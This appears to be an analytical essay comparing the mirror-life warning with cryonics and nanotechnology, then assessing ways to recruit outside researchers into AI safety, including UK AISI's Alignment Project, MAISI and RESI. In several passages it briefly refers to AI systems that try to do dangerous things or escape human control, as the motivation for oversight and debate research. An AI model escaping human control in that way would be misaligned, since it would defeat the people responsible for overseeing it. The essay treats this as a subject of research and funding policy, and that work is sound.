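In 2026 security specialists had evidence of real AI hacks, but most of those who spoke publicly still rejected the predictions of catastrophe that others drew from them. By contrast, a group of biologists accepted a warning in 2024 about a kind of bacterium that doesn't exist and that nobody yet knows how to make. They concluded that it might kill a large share of the world's plants and animals, including people, even though some of them had been working towards making it.

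Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had much less success with scientists in the fields closest to theirs. They wanted support for a new idea rather than an end to an old one, and after several decades most scientists still avoided associating with them.

### Why mirror life could be dangerous

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds DNA from right-handed molecules and proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. It couldn't evolve from ordinary life, because swapping a few molecules at a time would break the organism. Somebody would have to build it in a laboratory, and a bacterium would be the simplest kind to build.

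*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, described the danger. Immune systems detect bacteria with receptors that fit molecules of a particular shape, and mirror molecules would often fit badly. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might go undetected and multiply until they killed their host. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them, so mirror bacteria could persist in the environment and keep infecting people, animals and crops.

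James Smith, who co-wrote the article, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that his first question was what mirror bacteria would eat. Some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and the bacterium *E. coli* can grow on those alone. A mirror version could do the same, and human blood seems to contain enough of these nutrients. Smith also cited inherited disorders to show how much people depend on detecting bacteria early. In one disorder, many of the receptors that detect bacteria don't work properly, and roughly 30% of patients die before the age of two.

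Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out mirror life causing lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They thought the ability to make it was probably at least a decade away, but that containment could fail once it existed, and that no treatment could protect whole ecosystems.

### How biologists turned against their own project

Chemists had raised the possible danger of mirror life before, but almost nobody followed it up. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recounts that after a team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, other chemists wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life".

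The fullest history is *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, a leading builder of synthetic cells, recalls that everybody there thought the idea was cool. The foundation then gave about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Funders in China and Germany also supported work on mirror biology. Glass later pointed out that the meeting had included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists. Chemists and biologists also didn't realise how much progress the other group had made.

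The people who investigated the danger came from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, the funder that Ngo criticised for pushing alignment researchers towards mainstream machine learning, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. According to Ornes, someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking at mirror life, and in 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study this and other risks. Zimmer (2024) reports instead in the *New York Times* that Esvelt took his concerns to Open Philanthropy. The two accounts may describe different moments, but in both, the inquiry began with people who were already looking for catastrophic risks. Adamala has said she is embarrassed that she wasn't the first to raise the risk.

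Esvelt wasn't an expert in every relevant field, so in February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, and took the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew. None of them could reassure him. Relman and Jack Szostak, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, then worked with a larger group that included Adamala. Through late 2023 and early 2024, they asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat.

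Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first thought the immune system could cope with mirror bacteria, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. When he looked more closely, he found that the cells that first detect an invader might miss mirror bacteria, so the body might never start making enough antibodies. Glass was also incredulous when Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him in early 2024. As they went through the arguments, he began to feel ill, because his own work on synthetic cells might help someone make mirror bacteria.

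These conversations stayed private for more than two years. Relman has said the scientists didn't want to be alarmist or sound like crackpots. In late 2024 they briefed the White House, American research funders, the United Nations and several governments. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that Glass briefed a security committee of synthetic biologists in confidence a few weeks before publication.

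On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published the article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. In the report, they acknowledged that publicising a threat isn't always the best way to reduce it, but they thought well-meaning scientists would probably end up making mirror bacteria if nobody warned them.

The scientists wanted to end research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and to limit a few late steps, such as making a complete mirror genome. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror-image molecules for medicine, and thought much research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. Adamala and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells, a clear case of a warning changing what researchers do. The inquiry also changed Smith's plans. He had expected to work on AI safety in the longer term, but left his other work within two weeks of hearing about mirror life.

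### Who agreed, and about what?

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, and a German expert committee endorsed the analysis of the risks. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders of science have said they won't pay for research that leads to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General asked researchers to agree on clear limits.

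Researchers have found it much harder to agree on those limits. Much of the argument is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Adamala would stop short of making one because she thinks it would be fairly straightforward to get from there to a self-replicating organism. Glass has warned that a working mirror ribosome would be a giant step towards mirror life. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade trying to make one. He thinks it could produce useful medicines and is a long way from a living organism. Michael Kay, who signed the *Science* article and develops mirror-image drugs, was undecided. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that preventing mirror life was proving harder than people might think, despite broad agreement that nobody should create it.

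Other scientists doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Zadeh that mirror organisms would face fierce competition and struggle to find food. Ornes reports that Ellington put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Some critics note that certain sugars on living cells already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both. Alexander Titus, who sits on a US commission on biotechnology, complained that a doomsday scenario was distracting people from real biological threats. AI ethics researchers make a similar complaint about warnings that AI could cause extinction.

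Most people in synthetic biology may not have a view on mirror life. In October 2025 Zadeh attended the only talk on it at a synthetic biology event in Paris with about 5,000 visitors. In a quick poll, most of the audience had heard little or nothing about mirror life, even though they had chosen to attend that talk. The 38 authors had persuaded many influential scientists and several institutions within a year, but the wider field had hardly noticed.

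### Did the danger have to be visible?

A visible danger isn't always necessary to change researchers' minds, although Critch expected people to become more receptive as technology became more frightening. The synthetic biologists who met in Virginia in 2019 were enthusiastic about mirror life, which had hurt no one and had no demonstration comparable to an AI system breaking into a network. They changed their minds by reading existing research and talking to specialists in other fields.

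Visible progress may still have helped. Relman said the risk was almost purely theoretical 20 years ago, when scientists could make little more than mirror proteins. By 2022, two researchers at Westlake University had made mirror enzymes that could produce mirror RNA from mirror genes. Without advances like this, Relman's colleagues might have had no reason to spend months on the question. But much of the progress had happened by 2019, and it made mirror life look like an exciting project. Adamala and Glass became worried only after people with different expertise examined what a mirror organism would do.

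The argument was also unusually easy to divide among specialists. An immunologist could judge whether a receptor would recognise a mirror molecule, and a microbiologist could judge whether bacteria would grow on the available food. Experiments on ordinary organisms could answer much of both questions. The sceptical blogger who talked to Ladish and Tyre complained that observation could settle few of the questions raised by arguments about AI and extinction. If that is true, a similar panel on AI might not reach similar agreement.

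Failing to refute the mirror life argument is much weaker evidence for it than confirming it would be. Nobody can test the argument by releasing a mirror bacterium, so a mistaken prediction could go uncorrected for a long time. The published accounts also concentrate on people who became convinced and leave out how many experts heard the argument privately and declined to join, so it is hard to know how persuasive it was.

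### How cryonicists and nanotechnologists fell out with their neighbours

Open Philanthropy had earlier studied how young fields grow. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked for fields that resembled AI risk research as it stood in 2016. He found two that had grown especially slowly.

Cryonics means preserving people at low temperature after current medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects by bonding atoms with great precision. Its advocates had promoted it since the mid-1980s without attracting much money or scientific interest.

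In both cases, Muehlhauser found that early advocates had sought a popular audience before doing much technical work. They got a lot of media coverage, which irritated the nearest established scientists: cryobiologists for cryonics and chemists for nanotechnology. Many felt that an idea with no good scientific support was getting more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by dismissing the work of these scientists, whose skills and support they needed.

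The established scientists responded with boundary work, the things a scientific community does to mark some people or ideas as outside legitimate science. Muehlhauser gives these examples from cryonics:

- Cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue.
- Their professional societies passed over members with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign.
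- They changed society bylaws to keep out new members who supported cryonics.
- They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own.
- They urged the California board that regulates funeral directors and embalmers to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

Most of these episodes come from "Cold War", a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin. Muehlhauser warns that Darwin may be biased. A cryobiologist might describe the same events as an attempt to protect grieving families from a false promise. Some of the events Darwin describes, such as a change to the bylaws, should have left written records, but Muehlhauser does not say that he checked them.

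The nanotechnology story has fewer specific episodes. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which soon made up most of what people called nanotechnology. Muehlhauser also quotes a 2004 account by Regis, who wrote that some scientists had always considered Drexler part of the "lunatic fringe". Regis thought critics had landed a possibly decisive blow when *Chemical and Engineering News* published a series on the dispute. Muehlhauser relied partly on private conversations with early advocates, so this account also leans towards their side, and he could not publish the notes from those conversations.

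Muehlhauser was very unsure whether publicity and rudeness had held back cryonics or nanotechnology. Both fields might have grown slowly simply because their central claims were doubtful. If so, cryobiologists and chemists were right to be sceptical, even if some of them behaved badly.

### What was different about mirror life?

| | Mirror life | Cryonics | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
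| Who spoke | Prominent biologists, some of whom had worked towards it | Cryonicists, with some support from cryobiologists | Drexler and a small number of supporters |
| Evidence before seeking publicity | A long review of existing research | Little technical work | Little technical work |
| What advocates wanted | An end to one distant project | Acceptance and research on a new practice | Research on a new technology |
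| What the neighbouring field could lose | A scientific ambition and perhaps a way to make drugs | Reputation and attention | Attention and perhaps funding |

The biologists had little to stop, so they had less reason to resist than one might expect when scientists are asked to stop something rather than support something new. Mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and Smith thought their foreseeable benefits were minor and that no strong commercial interest would push for them. Adamala could go on building ordinary synthetic cells. A chemist who supported Drexler, by contrast, might have had to share research money with an approach that other chemists ridiculed.

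The dispute over the ribosome fits this explanation. Zhu opposes stopping there, and he would lose ten years of work if researchers agreed to it. But he also knows more than almost anyone about how hard it is to make a mirror ribosome, so he could have good scientific reasons to be sceptical. We can't tell from his opposition whether the lost work or his expertise matters more.

AI researchers would have far more to lose than the biologists did. Smith contrasted mirror life with AI, which could bring massive benefits as well as massive risks. A demand to stop developing the most advanced AI would threaten many researchers' jobs and their employers' main business. Like Ellington's critics in biology, mathematicians who called for an emergency response to AI in 2026 were judging a danger partly from outside the work that would have to change.

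The speakers' standing probably mattered too. An unknown researcher with the same argument might not have got a meeting with Szostak. But standing is hard to separate from evidence, because good evidence attracts respected supporters. If cryonicists had frozen and revived a large mammal, some prominent cryobiologists would presumably have come to support cryonics, whatever cryonicists had said about them before.

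### How much can three cases show?

Mirror life shows that researchers can turn against their own project before its dangers are visible. It doesn't show how often they would, or which part of the process persuaded them. The biologists had more prestige, better evidence, less publicity at the start and less to lose than the people in the nanotechnology and cryonics cases. Because all these differences favoured persuasion, three cases aren't enough to tell which of them mattered.

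Two of Muehlhauser's other cases make it harder to blame rudeness for a field's failure to persuade its neighbours. One is law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal questions. Its proponents were not polite to other legal scholars. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that people like the legal scholar Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles saying everything in it was wrong. Law schools still adopted the approach. Posner and his colleagues had a method that produced new results quickly, and conservative foundations paid for seminars and university programmes. By 1990, 40% of US federal judges had attended a training seminar in the subject.

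Bioethicists annoyed many doctors but succeeded without first winning them over. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, so courts and government commissions that needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s turned to the theologians and philosophers who had been studying it. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required students to take one in their first two years. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders had spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s. An established field's hostility may therefore matter less if governments or courts want what the newcomers offer.

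The cases are not independent either. Open Philanthropy published Muehlhauser's study two years before it began funding Esvelt, and the mirror life group avoided both mistakes the study described by doing the technical work before seeking publicity and asking its strongest potential critics for help. Nothing published suggests that the group was following the study's advice, but if it was, mirror life would be a test of the lesson rather than a separate case that led to it.

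The most useful comparison would be with private warnings that respected experts examined carefully and wrongly rejected. Such cases are hard to find. If Relman had told Esvelt at dinner that there was nothing to worry about, there would probably have been no working group or article in *Science*, and very few people would know about the conversation.

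## How can outside researchers be engaged without losing focus?

The biologists who investigated mirror life put specific questions to specialists who could answer them before seeking wider support. An AI safety group could approach another field similarly. People in AI safety have tried or planned several ways to do this without using up specialists' time or losing sight of their goals, and each has drawbacks.

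### Leaving outreach to other people

The simplest way to protect specialists' time is to have other people hold most of the conversations with outside researchers. Arkose, a small nonprofit, did this with experienced machine learning professionals such as professors and research engineers. Its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and Arkose reported that 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Arkose closed because it could not raise enough money. In its last appeal, it wrote that several funders considered it close to their bar for funding.

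"Accelerated" is vague enough that it could include someone who read a paper a month sooner than planned. A reader of Arkose's closing announcement asked whether the staff had tracked career changes or published research. A funder deciding whether to keep funding such an organisation would learn much more from those figures than from the 78%.

Outreach staff who don't do safety research may also lose detail when they explain it, and they will struggle with hard technical questions. A sensible compromise is for staff to find people, arrange meetings and follow up, while specialists join only for questions that need them.

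Organisations can also divide the work, with some training newcomers while others focus on research. Resolution, a nonprofit started in 2026 by researchers from the UK's AISI and the research group Timaeus, aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It doesn't plan to take on people who need a lot of mentoring and hopes sibling organisations will train them, which protects its own researchers' time. Resolution admits that this approach may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers, and that the field is already short of experienced researchers. The shortage would get worse if every organisation hired this way.

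### Choosing people and giving them a problem

Some organisers save time by approaching only people with particular skills. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, about an invitation-only meeting in London. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted more experts in software verification and in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, and was happy to include people who had never worked on AI safety. Choosing by skill makes sense because Gates mostly failed to predict which researchers a conversation would affect.

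The drawback is that organisers tend to choose fields whose value they can already see. Irving had worked on the theory of AI debate and knew what a complexity theorist might add to it. It is harder to invite an epidemiologist if nobody on the team knows what epidemiologists could contribute.

Outside researchers who are willing to help also need something to work on. The University of Sydney's late-2025 seminar series, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, started from the observation that many mathematicians want to help but "lack a clear entry point". Its organisers planned to write guiding questions with experts' input.

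UK AISI wrote a much larger set of questions for its grant programme, the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* starts with two: how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if the systems try, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI then breaks these into questions for particular disciplines, so that readers can go straight to their own. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, for example, asks for formal guarantees and impossibility results about methods in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

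Written questions save specialists from explaining the same background to every newcomer. They also make it harder for applicants to relabel existing projects as relevant, because a reviewer can check whether a project answers the question. AISI weakened this check somewhat by encouraging anyone who saw "connections between your research and these challenges" to apply, but it had a decent reason, since outsiders may notice connections that insiders missed.

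A list of problems can still direct researchers to the wrong ones. Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. If so, whoever writes a precise question has already done the hardest part, and may have done it badly. Wentworth might add that problems clear enough to list are often chosen because they are easy to work on rather than because they are important. One remedy is to include some questions that nobody knows how to state properly, and label them as such.

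UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates", so it was trying to change the field's agenda as well as recruit researchers. Someone who thinks the community is right to rate those areas low could fairly say this dilutes the field's focus.

### The Alignment Project's grants

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropic funders. OpenAI later added £5.6 million. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average was therefore about £450,000 per project.

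UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications.

UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants each had four weeks to improve their proposal with a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed it, which matters because a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal will probably want it to win. AISI normally pays successful applicants monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and requires a final evaluation report.

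All this help takes time. If each sponsor spent one day a week on each shortlisted applicant (an invented figure), that would take 404 days, or a little under two years of one specialist's work. AISI's default project length is a year, so 60 projects with one full-time researcher each would supply 60 years of research. Even if that research were worth only a tenth as much as a specialist's, the fund would gain the equivalent of six years of specialist research for about two years of specialist time.

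This leaves out the time spent reading 800 applications and supervising projects. It also assumes that none of the research would have happened anyway. If nine-tenths of it would have, the gain falls from six years to 0.6, which is less than the cost.

AISI has a test for relabelled work in another programme, the Challenge Fund. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the fund is for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five published criteria include originality but not this condition. Paying by milestones would not catch relabelling either, because someone continuing an existing project is especially likely to reach the milestones on time.

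It can be hard to judge what is new in some of the funded projects. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, plan to study "memory design", among other things. Developers can build an AI system to forget selected information, which might let them influence its behaviour in ways that aren't possible with people. Economists probably weren't already working on that.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method that Silverstein helped develop. It might make the results of training easier to predict and so help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. But they will also test whether a change to the models' design makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would like. Part of the project could be new safety research and part a continuation of earlier work. A third grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by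 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. LawZero was already trying to build safe AI, so the grant supported core safety work rather than drawing in outsiders.

The fund has begun to produce results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a September 2026 paper, acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). One acknowledgement doesn't show that the money drew anyone in from another field. AISI expected most projects to last six months to two years, so many of the results are probably still to come.

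AISI had said that a second round would open in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Irving and some colleagues from the team that ran the fund left to start Resolution, but their departure may not have caused the pause. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for leaving and mentions staying on as an adviser. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing to change topic would have found no second round to apply to. Funders who want people to take career risks should be careful about promising money that may not come.

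### MAISI and RESI

A separate institute can train many newcomers at once, so safety organisations don't have to teach each one individually. In September 2026, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which is meant to do this. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that MAISI has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester.

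Tsimerman wants to get participants up to speed on existing theories quickly. They will attend seminars, join working groups and hear guest lecturers. The first full research semester starts in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, so the training is still a plan.

Teaching existing theory first should reduce the reinvention that language researchers complained about. It still takes specialists' time, but one lecture can serve 30 people. MAISI will also publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. This suits established faculty, whose careers suffer less than a doctoral student's from a semester without journal papers. Publishing this way removes one reason to choose easy, publishable problems, but it also removes a check on mistakes, so someone at the institute will have to review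 the work. The bigger challenge will be keeping participants focused after they return to departments that reward them for papers in their old subjects.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a different idea of what outsiders should do. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to do so. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

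RESI compares AI safety today with early cryptography, when people kept breaking codes and patching them. Modern cryptography began once researchers defined "secure" precisely and invented methods that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI aims to do the same for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Before building a system, developers would specify safety properties and analyse whether the design guarantees them, instead of looking for failures afterwards.

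RESI plans to run working groups and a visitor programme, and to test promising methods in real systems. In September it had not yet chosen the groups' topics or leaders. Possible topics included incentives, law and cryptographic methods for AI safety. It also intends to develop the mechanisms and guarantees it describes.

MAISI will first teach mathematicians what is already known in AI safety, whereas RESI's founders expect to redefine some of the problems using methods from cryptography. They might find something that no insider would have listed, but they might also drift towards questions that cryptographers are good at answering. A very capable AI system might also violate an assumption that nobody thought to write down, and any guarantee that depended on it would then fail. Tests in real systems and visitors who know those systems well could catch some of these problems.

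Goldwasser is also one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, according to UK AISI. Gowers, too, started with a small advisory job. Advising is a much smaller commitment than changing careers, and it may lead some outsiders to do more, though Goldwasser could easily have founded RESI without the advisory role.

Institutes also have to decide who chooses the problems. Harvard CMSA reports that the mathematicians who met at Harvard wanted their proposed partnerships to be "guided by the mathematics community". That is reasonable if the aim is to protect mathematics. But if mathematicians alone choose the problems at a safety institute, they may favour those that produce good mathematics. Safety researchers should have some say, even if this takes more of their time.

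### How openly should people talk about extinction?

Hobbhahn found that people took AI safety less seriously when he began with existential risk. He recommends starting with a technical problem, such as understanding what happens inside a model, and he usually discussed extinction only if asked. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues wrote for academics in 2021, took a similar approach. Hendrycks later explained in a post that much of the audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covers many of the same research areas and explains how each relates to existential risk.

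Critch did the opposite in ARCHES, naming existential safety in the title so that readers wouldn't put off thinking about the danger. Each approach may have suited its audience, since Critch was writing mainly for people who already had some interest in the subject, while many of the PhD students Hobbhahn met were hearing about it for the first time.

There is little direct evidence. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* compares machine learning researchers' reactions to eight introductions. The researchers preferred "More is Different for AI", a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt. Their least favourites were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a report by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from AI that seeks power. This slightly supports Hobbhahn's view. However, the introductions differed in many ways besides how openly they discussed extinction,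 and researchers can like a text without changing their work. Gates presented the arguments for danger directly, and many people still reported a lasting effect.

Saying little about extinction could damage trust. A researcher who spends a year making models easier to interpret, then learns that the funder's real concern was human extinction, may feel tricked and tell colleagues. The academic who replied to Hobbhahn found that left-leaning colleagues responded to arguments about bias and unemployment, libertarians to censorship, and conservatives, surprisingly often, to existential risk itself. Each of these concerns may be sincere, but academics talk to one another, and someone who gives every group a different reason will start to seem insincere.

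Work by researchers who were never told its larger purpose could also drift from that purpose, since they have less reason to check that a method will work on more powerful systems.

Being open about existential risk also has drawbacks. Some people will leave before they hear the technical problem, and others will conclude that the speaker is an alarmist. Openness doesn't reliably keep research focused on that risk, because an applicant can copy the phrase "existential risk" into a grant proposal as easily as the word "safety".

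Separating the question of when to mention extinction from whether to mention it would resolve much of the dispute. Starting with a technical problem is ordinary good teaching. Researchers should hear the purpose before they commit months of work, because it could affect their decision. Leaving the purpose out is harder to defend in a paper than in a conversation, where people can ask about it, although Hendrycks did explain the choice publicly.

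AISI's call for research takes a middle course by describing AI systems that might try to do dangerous things without requiring applicants to believe that such systems could end humanity. MAISI is more direct, since Tsimerman openly discusses extinction. Mathematicians who give up a semester to attend should at least know why the institute exists.

### A plan for approaching complexity theorists

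Suppose a small AI safety group wants help from complexity theorists with debate between two AI systems. Ideally, honest argument would be an equilibrium, where neither system could do better by changing only its own strategy. But Resolution's founders point out that such an equilibrium is useless if practical training never reaches it. So the group asks the theorists which kinds of debate allow a realistic training process to reach it, and how much computation that takes. A proof that training can't reach it in some important case would also count as an answer.

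Two specialists spend a total of 60 hours writing three questions like this one and trying them out on an outside theorist. For each question, they state what would count as progress and whether an answer could make AI more capable. Hendrycks's post is a useful model because it rates research areas by importance, neglect and tractability, and considers their side effects on capabilities. It also suggests where relabelling existing work is easiest, since fewer people can claim to have already been working on a neglected question. For example, many researchers already study how to defend models against misleading inputs, but Hendrycks counted only a handful working on AI that avoids seeking power.

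An organiser who doesn't do safety research picks 60 theorists by reading their recent papers. The organiser starts the invitation with the technical questions, then explains that the group wants to prevent AI from escaping human control, that some members think such an escape could cause extinction, and that theorists can take part without agreeing. Twenty theorists come to a two-day workshop, which takes the specialists another 60 hours, including preparation.

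Before the workshop, each of the 20 participants writes half a page about what they expect to work on over the next 18 months. They can then apply for five six-month grants of £50,000. If more than five applications are good enough, the group draws lots. This means turning down some good proposals at random, but it allows a fair comparison between funded and unfunded applicants. The numbers are too small for reliable statistics, but if most of the unfunded applicants do the proposed work anyway, the grants were probably unnecessary.

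| Task | Specialist hours |
|---|---:|
| Writing and testing three questions | 60 |
| Preparing and running the workshop | 60 |
| Reviewing applications | 30 |
| Mentoring five grant holders, 30 hours each | 150 |
| Total | 300 |

Eighteen months after the workshop, assessors who don't know who won a grant compare each applicant's work with the half-page plan and with papers from before the workshop. The organiser first removes titles, abstracts and introductions so that relabelling doesn't influence the assessors. They judge whether the question, method or main assumptions differ from what the applicant was going to do anyway, and whether the result would change what a debate specialist does.

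| | Useful to a debate specialist | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the earlier plan | Changed work | A real change that didn't help |
| Matches the earlier plan | Useful work that needed no outreach | Relabelling, if the author now calls it safety research |

An applicant could cheat by writing a vague plan, so the assessors also need the older papers. A serious attempt that fails should count as changed work if the write-up would save others from repeating it. Otherwise the test would reward people for choosing easy problems, as Wentworth feared.

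The group sets its stopping rule before sending any invitations. If fewer than five suitable applications arrive, it stops after 150 specialist hours and makes no grants. If it makes the five grants, it runs a second round only if at least two lead to changed work.

The figure of two comes from the break-even model. A six-month grant pays for about 750 hours of research. If each hour is worth half an hour of core work, one success is worth 375 core hours, which is more than the 300 the group puts in. Requiring a second success allows for the chance that one of the two researchers would have changed topic anyway. If the research is worth only a tenth as much as core work, each success is worth 75 core hours, and the group needs four to break even. The group should choose between a half and a tenth before it starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever lets it continue.

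These figures leave out the £250,000 in grants, which could have paid for existing safety research. They also leave out anything the grant holders do for the field after their six months, so a cautious funder could reasonably set a different threshold from an optimistic one.

The organiser's job may depend on a second round, so someone else should apply the rule. The funder could withhold the money until the assessors finish. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant with a similar structure, in which $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. For the complexity theorists, the money should depend on how many projects changed, since a group can hire many people without changing anyone's research.

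Theoretical work can be slow, so the group might allow one six-month extension if the assessors can name a specific result that is nearly finished. After that it stops, tells the participants why, and leaves the three questions online. A theorist who finds one of them later can still work on it without taking more of the specialists' time.
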